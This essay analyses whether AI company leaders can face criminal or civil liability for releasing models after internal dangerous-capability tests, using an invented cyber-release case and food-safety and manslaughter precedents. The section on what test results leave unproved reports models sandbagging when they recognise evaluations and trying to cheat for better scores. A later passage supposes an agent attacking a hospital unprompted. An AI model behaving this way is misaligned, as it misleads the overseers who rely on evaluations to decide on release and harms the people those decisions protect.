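# Liability of AI company leaders who ignore internal safety warnings

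## Test results, decision-makers and degrees of fault

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Company leaders receive the results and can release the model anyway. If someone is then hurt, any fine or lawsuit usually targets the company, because the law treats it as a person separate from its leaders. Whether the leaders can also be made to pay or sent to prison for the decision is a separate question, and there are now calls for laws that would hold AI executives personally liable in these ways.

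Here, "leaders" means directors, who sit on the board that supervises the company, and officers, such as the chief executive, who run it. Some legal standards depend on what a leader knew, as when the chief executive saw the danger and went ahead. Others depend on a failure to supervise, as when the board had no way of hearing bad news, or heard it and did not react. Criminal law, corporate law and tort law each have versions of both standards, and these can lead to different outcomes on the same facts.

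Most of the warnings start inside the company. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society relies heavily, and to a large extent unavoidably, on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. The first step is therefore to understand what the developers' tests measure and who hears about the results.

### What the tests measure

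A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a typical cyber test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Testers often omit such safeguards to learn what a model could do for someone who had got past them.

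Test scores are hard to interpret without agreed thresholds for concern. Developers set these in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which test results require which safeguards or a delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber ability. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. These rules may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way.

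In practice, test results tend to become conclusive over weeks. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet it, the first of the company's models to do so. For those two weeks, OpenAI's leaders had a serious warning but no confirmed finding. Leaders will often have to make decisions in that position.

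### From the testers to the chief executive

Escalation means passing a warning up to someone with the power to act on it. At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of internal safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, running further tests or adding stronger protections. Company leadership makes the final decision and, under the Preparedness Framework, can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Through these briefings, the committee learns of bad results from the same executives whose decisions it oversees.

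OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, also commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Anyone who later has to prove what the leaders knew would want to start with that record.

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of what the company's models can do, what protections they have and how much danger remains. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. On its face, this lets the officer hold up a release by withholding approval.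 The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

The board normally hears afterwards, but it and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a report would be remarkable from a liability standpoint, because leaders would have signed a statement of the danger together with the decision to go ahead. But it would not necessarily show that they broke their own rules. Anthropic separates its plans as a company from its recommendations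 for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Staff at Anthropic can also bypass the chain by reporting suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and prompt notice of any that prove justified and involve a material safety risk. But the process is for breaches of the policy, so a tester who thinks the chief executive has made a terrible decision that the policy allows has no clear right to use it.

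In both companies, the practical power to stop a release lies with the top executives. A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so directors who learn of a test result in time can also stop a release, whether or not the framework gives them a vote. Executives sometimes hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

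The leaders who receive the warnings also control the jobs of the testers who produce them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What a result leaves unproved

Tests can miss a danger. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later improve the same model's performance. A test can also be broken. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that no model could have solved it, which means a failing score would not have been evidence of low ability.

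A newer difficulty is that a model may perform significantly differently in an evaluation than in real conditions, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". The framework's remedy is to find a test that overcomes the effect, or else to assume a cautiously high figure for what the model can do. Sandbagging may arise, for instance, when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that this awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes. Monitoring models is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

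Tests can also overstate a danger. A simulated network only approximates a real one, and a model tested without safeguards is more dangerous than the product customers will get. A model may also cheat to get a good score, and AISI has seen models try. OpenAI says explicitly that reaching a preset score does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold. The company also considers attempts by human experts to elicit harmful behaviour, and tests by outside parties, before making what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out, so even an official finding may reflect uncertainty about whether the model had crossed it.

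A warning is therefore evidence of risk, not proof of future harm. A leader who ignored one can say so in their defence, but this will probably help them less than it first seems. Under several of the standards below, a leader is at fault simply for taking a risk they should not have taken, even if nobody was certain that harm would follow.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade blame by how careless a person was and by what was in their mind. The exact definitions vary from place to place, and gross negligence is especially slippery, since some courts push it very close to recklessness. In outline the grades are these:

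- Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one saw the risk. A driver fiddles with the radio and misses a red light.
- Gross negligence is an extreme version of the same failing. A driver passes a school at twice the speed limit as the children come out, thinking about dinner.
- Recklessness is knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and running it anyway. A mechanic warns a driver that the brakes may fail, and the driver sets off down a mountain road.
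- Knowledge, as a grade of fault, is awareness that harm is practically certain. A driver late for a flight ploughs through a crowded crossing, sure of hitting someone and not wishing to.
- Bad faith, in company law, includes knowingly failing to do the job one owes to the company. A night watchman signs the log for rounds he knows he hasn't walked.

Bad faith differs from recklessness in kind rather than degree. A reckless leader consciously disregards a risk, going ahead despite seeing the danger to others. Bad faith, in the form that matters most here, is conscious disregard of a duty, where the leader knows they are not doing their job for the company. A watchman who knowingly neglects his watch acts in bad faith even if he honestly believes no burglar will come. A chief executive can recklessly endanger strangers without this kind of bad faith, while working hard for the shareholders.

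"Knowledge" is also easy to misread. A chief executive who has read an alarming report knows about a *risk*, which points to recklessness, but that is well short of knowing that people will die.

Of the degrees of fault, negligence has had the most direct bearing on AI developers so far. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But following those standards doesn't rule out negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. The court found fault even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver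 was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. A developer whose safeguards match those of its rivals could lose a case on similar reasoning.

### Three kinds of case

A prosecution is a case the state brings to punish a crime. Victims do not control whether the state brings one. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison.

An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, can bring their own suit for compensation under tort law, which deals with wrongful injuries. The claimant usually has to show only that their version is more likely true than not, but must also show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect causation to be hard to prove with AI, because many others may stand between the developer and the victim, and some victims may never learn that AI was involved. They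 found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan notes that by 2026 courts had started on the first major batch of such suits. Both works mainly discuss the company as defendant, and making the chief executive pay personally takes a further step.

A derivative suit is one that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own leaders. They claim that the leaders harmed the company, for example by exposing it to fines, settlements and a ruined reputation. Any damages go to the company, so a bereaved family gets nothing from the suit.

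### The running example

This section tests each standard on the same invented case. A developer runs a cyber evaluation on a new model, and the model completes attacks on 6 of 20 simulated company networks. The threshold in the developer's published safety framework is 5. The safety team asks for an eight-week delay. The chief executive releases the model after three days. Three months later, a customer's AI agent running on the model disables a hospital network, and two patients die.

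Twenty networks is a small sample. If each network is an independent try, a model that would succeed on 20% of networks over the long run will still reach the threshold of 5 in about 37% of tests. A model that would succeed on 30% will miss it in about 24%. A score of 6 is above the published threshold, and a leader would have to take it seriously, but it does not show precisely how capable the model is.

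An eight-week delay would have ended before the hospital attack, so the delay alone would not obviously have saved anyone. The question is whether the team could have used those eight weeks to build safeguards that would have stopped the agent.

Real frameworks cover much larger disasters than this one. OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the invented developer's threshold is similar, its chief executive could argue that the warning was about something else. A defence lawyer would certainly make that argument, but it looks weak because the danger identified was computer attacks and a computer attack happened.

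The case comes in five variants, which differ mainly in what the chief executive knew and did:

- Variant A: the chief executive read the report and overruled it.
- Variant B: a manager stopped the report on its way up. The chief executive released the model without having seen the result or the request for a delay.
- Variant C: the chief executive had told staff to send no written results, and so had no report to read.
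- Variant D: the chief executive read the report and ordered a fix, which proved inadequate. The model went out on the same three-day schedule.
- Variant E: the chief executive overruled the report, as in variant A, and no harm followed.

Variant C may be the least far-fetched of the five. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" behind formal compliance with the rules. The legal term for an individual doing this is wilful blindness, which means believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Whether variant C qualifies depends on what the chief executive suspected when giving the order. An executive who already feared a bad result is much closer to wilful blindness than one who merely disliked long documents or was following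 a lawyer's advice about what to put in writing.

In Variant E, the decision is the same but nobody is killed or injured. Nobody could therefore bring an injury suit, and shareholders would struggle to show that the company had lost anything. A prosecutor might still have a case if the offence is creating the danger.

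## Criminal recklessness: running a risk the leader knew about

A prosecutor who charges a chief executive with a reckless crime has to prove both recklessness and the other elements of a specific offence. American lawyers usually take the definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied in part. Section 2.02(2)(c), which UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

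The prosecutor must therefore prove five things: that the leader was aware of the risk, that the risk was substantial, that nothing justified it, that the leader went ahead regardless, and that doing so fell far below the standard of law-abiding conduct. In practice these overlap. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, a draft for rewriting the city's law, requires only that the person was aware of a substantial risk and that their conduct grossly deviated from reasonable care. Jurors probably think about it in much the same way.

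### What the leader knew

In variant A, where the chief executive read the report and overruled it, the report proves that the chief executive could have known the model beat 6 of 20 networks, against a threshold of 5. It doesn't prove that they did know, since executives receive many documents they never open. Better evidence would be a reply in which the chief executive argued about the score, or notes of the release meeting that record them turning down the eight-week delay. Either would make it hard for them to deny knowing the result.

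Where there is no such reply, a jury can still infer that the leader was aware of the risk. *People v. Hall* (Colorado Supreme Court, 2000) examines each element of recklessness. Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, out of control, and killed another skier. The court held that jurors may infer awareness from a defendant's training and experience, or from what a reasonable person with that background would have understood, but may not convict someone who was actually unaware. A chief executive who used to be a machine-learning researcher would find it hard to claim that they did not understand the cyber score.

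Manslaughter requires awareness of a risk of death, and a leader who knows the model's score may not be aware of that risk. A prosecutor would look for a document that connects the score to the risk, such as a safety team memo that mentions hospitals, or the passage in the safety framework explaining why cyber ability has a threshold. The leader doesn't have to foresee a particular victim, since a risk to people generally was enough in Hall's case.

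The best defence is honest disbelief. The Code excuses a mistake of fact that rules out recklessness, so a chief executive who sincerely thought the simulated networks were unrealistically easy targets did not consciously run the risk and was at most negligent, even if that belief was unreasonable. It would help the defence if the chief executive had written on the day of the release that the test was worthless because the networks had no defenders. A message complaining that the company could not let itself fall eight weeks behind would help the prosecution, because it gives a reason for going ahead that is unrelated to whether the warning was true.

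Leaders who say they didn't believe a risk was real are less credible if they were warned repeatedly. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and several explicit warnings. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that the charge required awareness of endangering someone's life, but not knowledge that death was highly probable. A single score one point over a threshold is much weaker evidence of awareness than the incidents and warnings in Knoller's case.

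Once a prosecutor has proved awareness, disregard is usually easy to prove, because the leader released the model despite the known risk. The case is harder to prove in Variant D, where the chief executive ordered a fix, because someone who honestly believes that a fix has worked no longer thinks they are running the risk. But the model was still released after three days. If nobody reran the evaluation, the chief executive had no evidence that the fix worked and must have known that. A prosecutor could argue that the chief executive only hoped it had worked. A clean retest before release would probably end the case.

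### How likely a disaster has to be

Two lower courts rejected the manslaughter charge against Hall. The county court thought that skiing too fast for the conditions was not dangerous enough, and the district court agreed with the result because it required death to be more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed the district court. A risk can be substantial even when its probability is well below 50 percent, if the possible harm is grave enough. The court gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, where the risk is substantial even though the chance of death is no better than one in six.

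A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths would cause 10 expected deaths, compared with one-sixth of a death for the revolver. By this measure, releasing the model is 60 times worse, but the disaster is also about 167 times less likely than the gunshot. The Colorado court told judges and juries to weigh likelihood against magnitude without telling them to multiply the two, and it had no reason to consider a case where the possible harm is so large and so unlikely.

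The expected number of deaths can't be the only test. A carmaker that sells ten million cars, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, can also expect 10 deaths, and is almost certain to cause at least one. Few people would call that reckless without knowing more about the cars. A jury would have to decide whether a remote chance of many deaths at once is worse than a near-certainty of scattered fatal accidents, and its decision is hard to predict. Given what is at stake, the case for calling the 1-in-1,000 risk substantial seems strong, but a prosecutor would be making a new kind of argument.

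In the running example, nobody has a figure like that. The 30% in the evaluation report is the rate at which the model beat simulated networks. To estimate the chance that a patient dies, one also needs the chances that someone will use the model to attack a hospital, that they will get past its safeguards, and that a successful attack will kill. With made-up figures of one in two, one in five and one in ten, the answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 in 1,000. Halving all three guesses lowers it to about 1 in 2,700, and doubling them raises it to about 1 in 42. Opposing expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than that. A prosecutor would do much better with an estimate that someone at the company wrote down and the chief executive read before the release.

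### Whether anything justified the risk

Even a very large risk can be justified. In the Colorado court's example, a surgeon may perform an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. The drafters of the Code also used a surgeon as an example. Their explanation, quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, requires that the surgeon reasonably think the patient has no other, safer chance. The drafters also conceded that no formula can settle the final judgment, and that the jury has to decide whether to condemn the conduct.

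In variant A, the chief executive chose between releasing the model after three days and releasing it after eight weeks, so the benefit to weigh is eight weeks of earlier use. The chief executive would want to tell the jury that the model may speed up medical research or find software flaws before criminals do, but its lifetime value is mostly irrelevant. Eight weeks could still matter if, for instance, hospitals urgently needed the model to repair their own networks, but the chief executive would need to have had a reason like that in mind at the time. Also, the two patients in the example had no say, unlike the surgeon's patient, who stands to gain from the operation and can refuse it.

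The other likely defence is that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model anyway. This has some force, since a release that adds nothing to the danger creates no extra risk. As an argument about the size of the risk, it requires the rival's model to be about as capable, as poorly protected and as easy to get, and to arrive within the eight weeks. The Code judges conduct by "the circumstances known to him", so a rival launch that the chief executive had not heard of would not help. A vague sense that somebody would release such a model soon seems weak. The argument might work on the question of gross deviation, because jurors may hesitate to call one executive a criminal if every developer in the industry releases models at this level.

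To prove a gross deviation, the prosecutor would point to the company's own safety framework. The company chose the threshold of 5 in advance, without the pressure of a launch date, and the chief executive then disregarded it in three days. This is good evidence, but it probably wouldn't be enough to convict on its own. A Massachusetts court considered the case of a nightclub owner who had left out fire doors shown on his approved building plans. It held that breaking the building law would not by itself prove recklessness, though jurors could consider it along with the other evidence. Breaking a voluntary framework is unlikely to count for more than breaking a statute.

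### Choosing not to know

In variant C the chief executive told staff to send no written results. The Supreme Court set out the modern American test for such willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court could think of no motive for withholding this except to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability.

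The Supreme Court set two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling may set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Model Penal Code does not require proof of avoidance. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue.

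An order to put nothing in writing looks like a deliberate act of avoidance, so variant C would depend on the first requirement, what the chief executive believed when giving the order. A chief executive who gave it a year earlier, as a general policy, can hardly have believed anything about a model that did not yet exist. If the order came the morning after a tester mentioned an alarming early run, the obvious inference is that the chief executive had the required belief. The order also leaves people free to talk. A chief executive who heard the result in conversation has actual knowledge, and the missing report only makes that knowledge harder to prove.

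A prosecutor may not need the doctrine of wilful blindness for a manslaughter charge, though. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, which is a higher grade of fault than recklessness. Anyone who thought a bad result highly probable was already aware of a substantial risk of it, though the prosecutor would still have to connect that result to a risk of death. The doctrine is more useful for offences that require knowledge, such as many kinds of fraud.

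Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as culpable as those who know, since it may depend on why they stayed blind. But he accepted that a jury may treat attempts to get rid of evidence as a sign of actual knowledge, which would hurt the case of the chief executive in variant C under both his view and the majority's.

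### Manslaughter and endangerment

Being reckless is not a crime in itself. Because two patients died, the obvious charge is involuntary manslaughter, which states that follow the Code define as recklessly causing a death. State law covers most homicides, so a local prosecutor would usually decide whether to bring the charge.

The nightclub case shows that the charge can reach a leader who was absent when people died. Barnett Welansky owned the Cocoanut Grove in Boston, where a fire killed hundreds of people on 28 November 1942. He had been in hospital for twelve days. A sixteen-year-old employee lit a match to see a light bulb and apparently set fire to an artificial palm tree. Many patrons died near exits that were locked, hidden or blocked. A jury convicted Welansky but acquitted his brother and an employee, who had taken over some of his duties. Welansky's sentence was 12 to 15 years.

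The state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944). It held that failing to act can be reckless when a person has a duty to act, and that Welansky had a duty to keep the premises safe for his customers. His absence did not excuse him, because he knew the club would keep running under the system he had set up. Fire is an ever-present danger in a public place, so the prosecution did not have to prove that he caused the fire, only that people died because he had disregarded their safety in the event of one. Massachusetts also has a harsher test of awareness than the Code. Someone who knows the facts can be reckless without realising the danger, if an ordinary person would have realised it, so honest disbelief would be a far weaker defence there.

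Using Welansky against the chief executive would be a stretch in variant B, in which a manager stops the report on its way up. A prosecutor might argue that the chief executive built a reporting system in which one person could bury a bad result, and that being absent when the report was stopped is no better an excuse than being in hospital, as Welansky was. But Welansky had spent most evenings at the club and had personally ordered some of the doors locked. The court also insisted that criminal responsibility is generally personal, and noted that nobody had shown he delegated the exits to anyone else, whereas the head of a large AI company delegates nearly everything. A prosecutor in variant B would do better with laws that punish leaders who should have prevented a harm, including the responsible officer doctrine, which does not require proof of knowledge for certain public-health offences.

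Leaving a model running once attacks begin is an omission, unlike releasing it, and the Code punishes omissions only where some law imposes a duty to act. Welansky owed a duty to customers he had invited in, but an AI company has no such relationship with the patients of a distant hospital. Creating a danger may be enough to create a duty, however. PastPaperHero's summary of *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, a 2002 Massachusetts case, describes defendants who accidentally started a fire and failed to report it. Six firefighters died, and the court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead. Prosecutors could make a similar argument against a chief executive who learned that attackers were using the model against hospitals and left it online, even if the original release was defensible.

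For variant E, where nobody gets hurt, the natural charge is reckless endangerment. Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecutor doesn't have to trace a death back to the release, which removes the hardest problems of proof, and a leader's guilt doesn't depend on whether anyone happened to be hurt. But the prosecutor has no victim to show the jury, only a test score and an argument about what might have happened. Defendants can also dispute who was in danger. In a Colorado Supreme Court case about attempted reckless manslaughter, *People v. Griego* (2018), the question was whether an actual, discernible person has to be at risk. A prosecutor in variant E would have to say whose life the model threatened. The maximum penalty for a misdemeanour under the Code is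 also only a year in jail, which is low for conduct that risks mass death.

### When somebody else commits the crime

Manslaughter also requires that the defendant caused the death. The first part of this requirement is factual causation. The prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safety team would have used the eight weeks to build something that stopped the attack. This is hard to prove because the safeguards never existed.

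The second part is whether the law will attribute a death to someone when another person did the killing. Courts have traditionally held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed crime breaks the chain of causation. If a customer set out to attack the hospital, the chief executive's lawyers would argue that the customer killed the patients and the company merely sold a tool. Prosecutors could reply that the evaluation measured the danger of exactly this kind of attack, and that it would be odd for the attack to excuse the release when the risk of it made the release reckless. *Welansky* gives this reply some support, since the court there treated who started the fire as irrelevant. But that fire was started accidentally with a match, and no court appears to have extended the reasoning to a software company whose customer commits a deliberate crime.

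The customer in the example could also have given the agent an innocent task, and the agent could have attacked the hospital on its own. In that case, no human criminal's act comes between the release and the deaths. Yet Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent that existing legal doctrines rely on. They propose treating the system's design, including its safety features, as evidence of its makers' choices. In variant A, the report the chief executive had is more direct evidence.

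A prosecutor might try to avoid the causation problem by charging the chief executive as an accomplice to the customer's crime, but this is unlikely to work because accomplices must intend to help. Just Security illustrates this requirement with two contrasting cases. Executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, went to prison or faced it after staff edited prostitution adverts to get them past the site's own moderation. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after repeated government warnings that some were illegal, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Selling a general-purpose model to everyone on the same terms looks much more like FedEx's conduct. In August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them.

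There are also few precedents for prosecuting technology makers for recklessness as such. After three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, Indiana charged the company with reckless homicide, on the theory that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. Just Security rates the present risk to AI developers as low, but lists suppressing internal warnings as one of the things that could change this.

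### The Peanut Corporation of America

The closest precedent for a leader who ignored test results is the case of Stewart Parnell, who owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America. The company sold peanut products to other food manufacturers, which often required a certificate showing that each lot had tested negative for bacteria. Some lots tested positive for salmonella. In June 2008, the quality manager at the company's Georgia plant wrote that one production line had a salmonella problem "at least every other week if not every week", but that retests by a different laboratory were negative.

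According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Parnell* (11th Cir. 2018), Parnell had the company retest lots that had tested positive until it got a negative result. The company shipped some product before the results arrived and some after a confirmed positive. When told that a shipment was waiting for salmonella results, Parnell replied "Just ship it", KQED reported. For Kellogg's, a large customer, the company attached test results from earlier lots to new ones. Over the year to January 2009, more than 60% of the peanut paste lots for Kellogg's had no bacterial testing.

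The resulting outbreak caused 714 known illnesses and put 166 people in hospital. The Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* puts the projected total at more than 22,000 cases, including nine deaths. A jury found Parnell guilty of 67 of 68 counts, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years. His brother, who handled the Kellogg's sales, got 20 years, and the quality manager got 5. Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal prison* (2025) reports that the brothers lost another challenge in August 2025.

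The counts were for conspiracy, fraud, selling misbranded and adulterated food, and obstructing the investigation by misleading federal inspectors, not for manslaughter. Bloomberg Law's *The 11th Circuit Upholds Longest Sentences Ever Imposed In Food Safety Prosecution* describes the indictment as centered on the company's lies to its commercial customers. The prosecutors agreed before trial not to present evidence of the nine deaths, though the jury heard about the illnesses. So the conviction rested mainly on lying about the danger. At sentencing, the judge considered the danger itself, finding that the brothers should have known they were creating a reckless risk of death or serious injury. He also considered losses to customers, which he put at between $100 million and $200 million in Stewart Parnell's case.

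Prosecutors probably chose fraud because it was easier to prove. They had certificates reporting negative tests and laboratory records that contradicted them. They did not have to trace a death to a particular jar or argue about how much risk is acceptable in peanut butter.

An AI company could commit the same sort of fraud. Suppose the invented developer reruns its cyber evaluation until the model scores below 5, then tells customers that the model passed. A model that would beat 30% of networks over the long run scores below 5 in about 24% of tests, so five independent runs give a roughly 74% chance of at least one "pass". The fraud would be reporting the one favourable run to customers who were relying on it and hiding the others. Rerunning a test is legitimate, and good evaluators do it often. In variant A, as described, the chief executive overruled the safety team without deceiving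 anyone, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness without evidence of deception.

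## Criminal liability for leaders who should have prevented the harm

When the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the Camp Fire, a deadly 2018 wildfire, its chief executive, who had joined after the fire, took responsibility in court on the company's behalf. A law review article, *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, considers whether his predecessor would have been a better target, but she had presumably not done the kind of act that California's manslaughter or arson laws require. A manslaughter charge in variant B, where a manager stopped the test report from going further up the company, would face much the same difficulty. Some statutes avoid it by basing liability on whether a leader had the power and the duty to prevent a harm, whatever they did or knew.

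### The drug wholesaler and the supermarket president

The main American rule of this kind is the responsible officer doctrine, which began with the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Some were adulterated or misbranded, and shipping such drugs is a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Joseph Dotterweich, its president and general manager, without proof that he knew about the bad drugs.

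The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on a "wholly helpless" public. Anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. The Court refused to define which employees this covered and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again. He consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore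 division was investigating and would take corrective action. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where a jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under its test, the prosecution must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so.

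An officer can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. They must produce some evidence, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power. The defence is narrow. Park's lawyer asked the jury what the head of such a large company was supposed to do except hire people he trusted. The Court observed that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, the president might still be able to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. The letter about Philadelphia also weakened his defence because it had put him on notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation. An AI company releases only a handful of major models a year, so its chief executive would find it even harder to argue that there were too many to check.

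Prosecutors in a case like Park's have much less to prove than in a manslaughter case. They don't have to show that any customer fell ill, because the offence is holding food where rodents may contaminate it. The Court also treated an officer's failure to use their authority as a sufficient causal link to the violation. If a similar law covered AI models, it could apply in variant E, where nobody is hurt, and the prosecutor would not have to prove what the safety team would have built in eight weeks.

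Three justices dissented, though they accepted much of the majority's account of the law. Justice Stewart said the majority's test used "the language of negligence" and agreed with it. But he objected that the trial judge had told jurors the issue was whether Park held a position of authority and responsibility in the situation. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to convict Park if they found him guilty. The case therefore left some doubt about whether a jury could convict an officer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

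### Three months in prison for the egg producers

That doubt matters more when the penalty is prison. The leading case is *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until the autumn of 2010. But before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and the result was negative.

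The DeCosters did hire consultants who had helped them get rid of salmonella at their farms in Maine, but the measures failed in Iowa. The sentencing judge found that the DeCosters had not followed all the advice. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people in the United States ill in 2010. When FDA inspectors arrived that August, they found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters near the hens.

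Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling eggs with false labels, and selling contaminated eggs. The father and son pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, as responsible officers. The government conceded that its investigation had found no one at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

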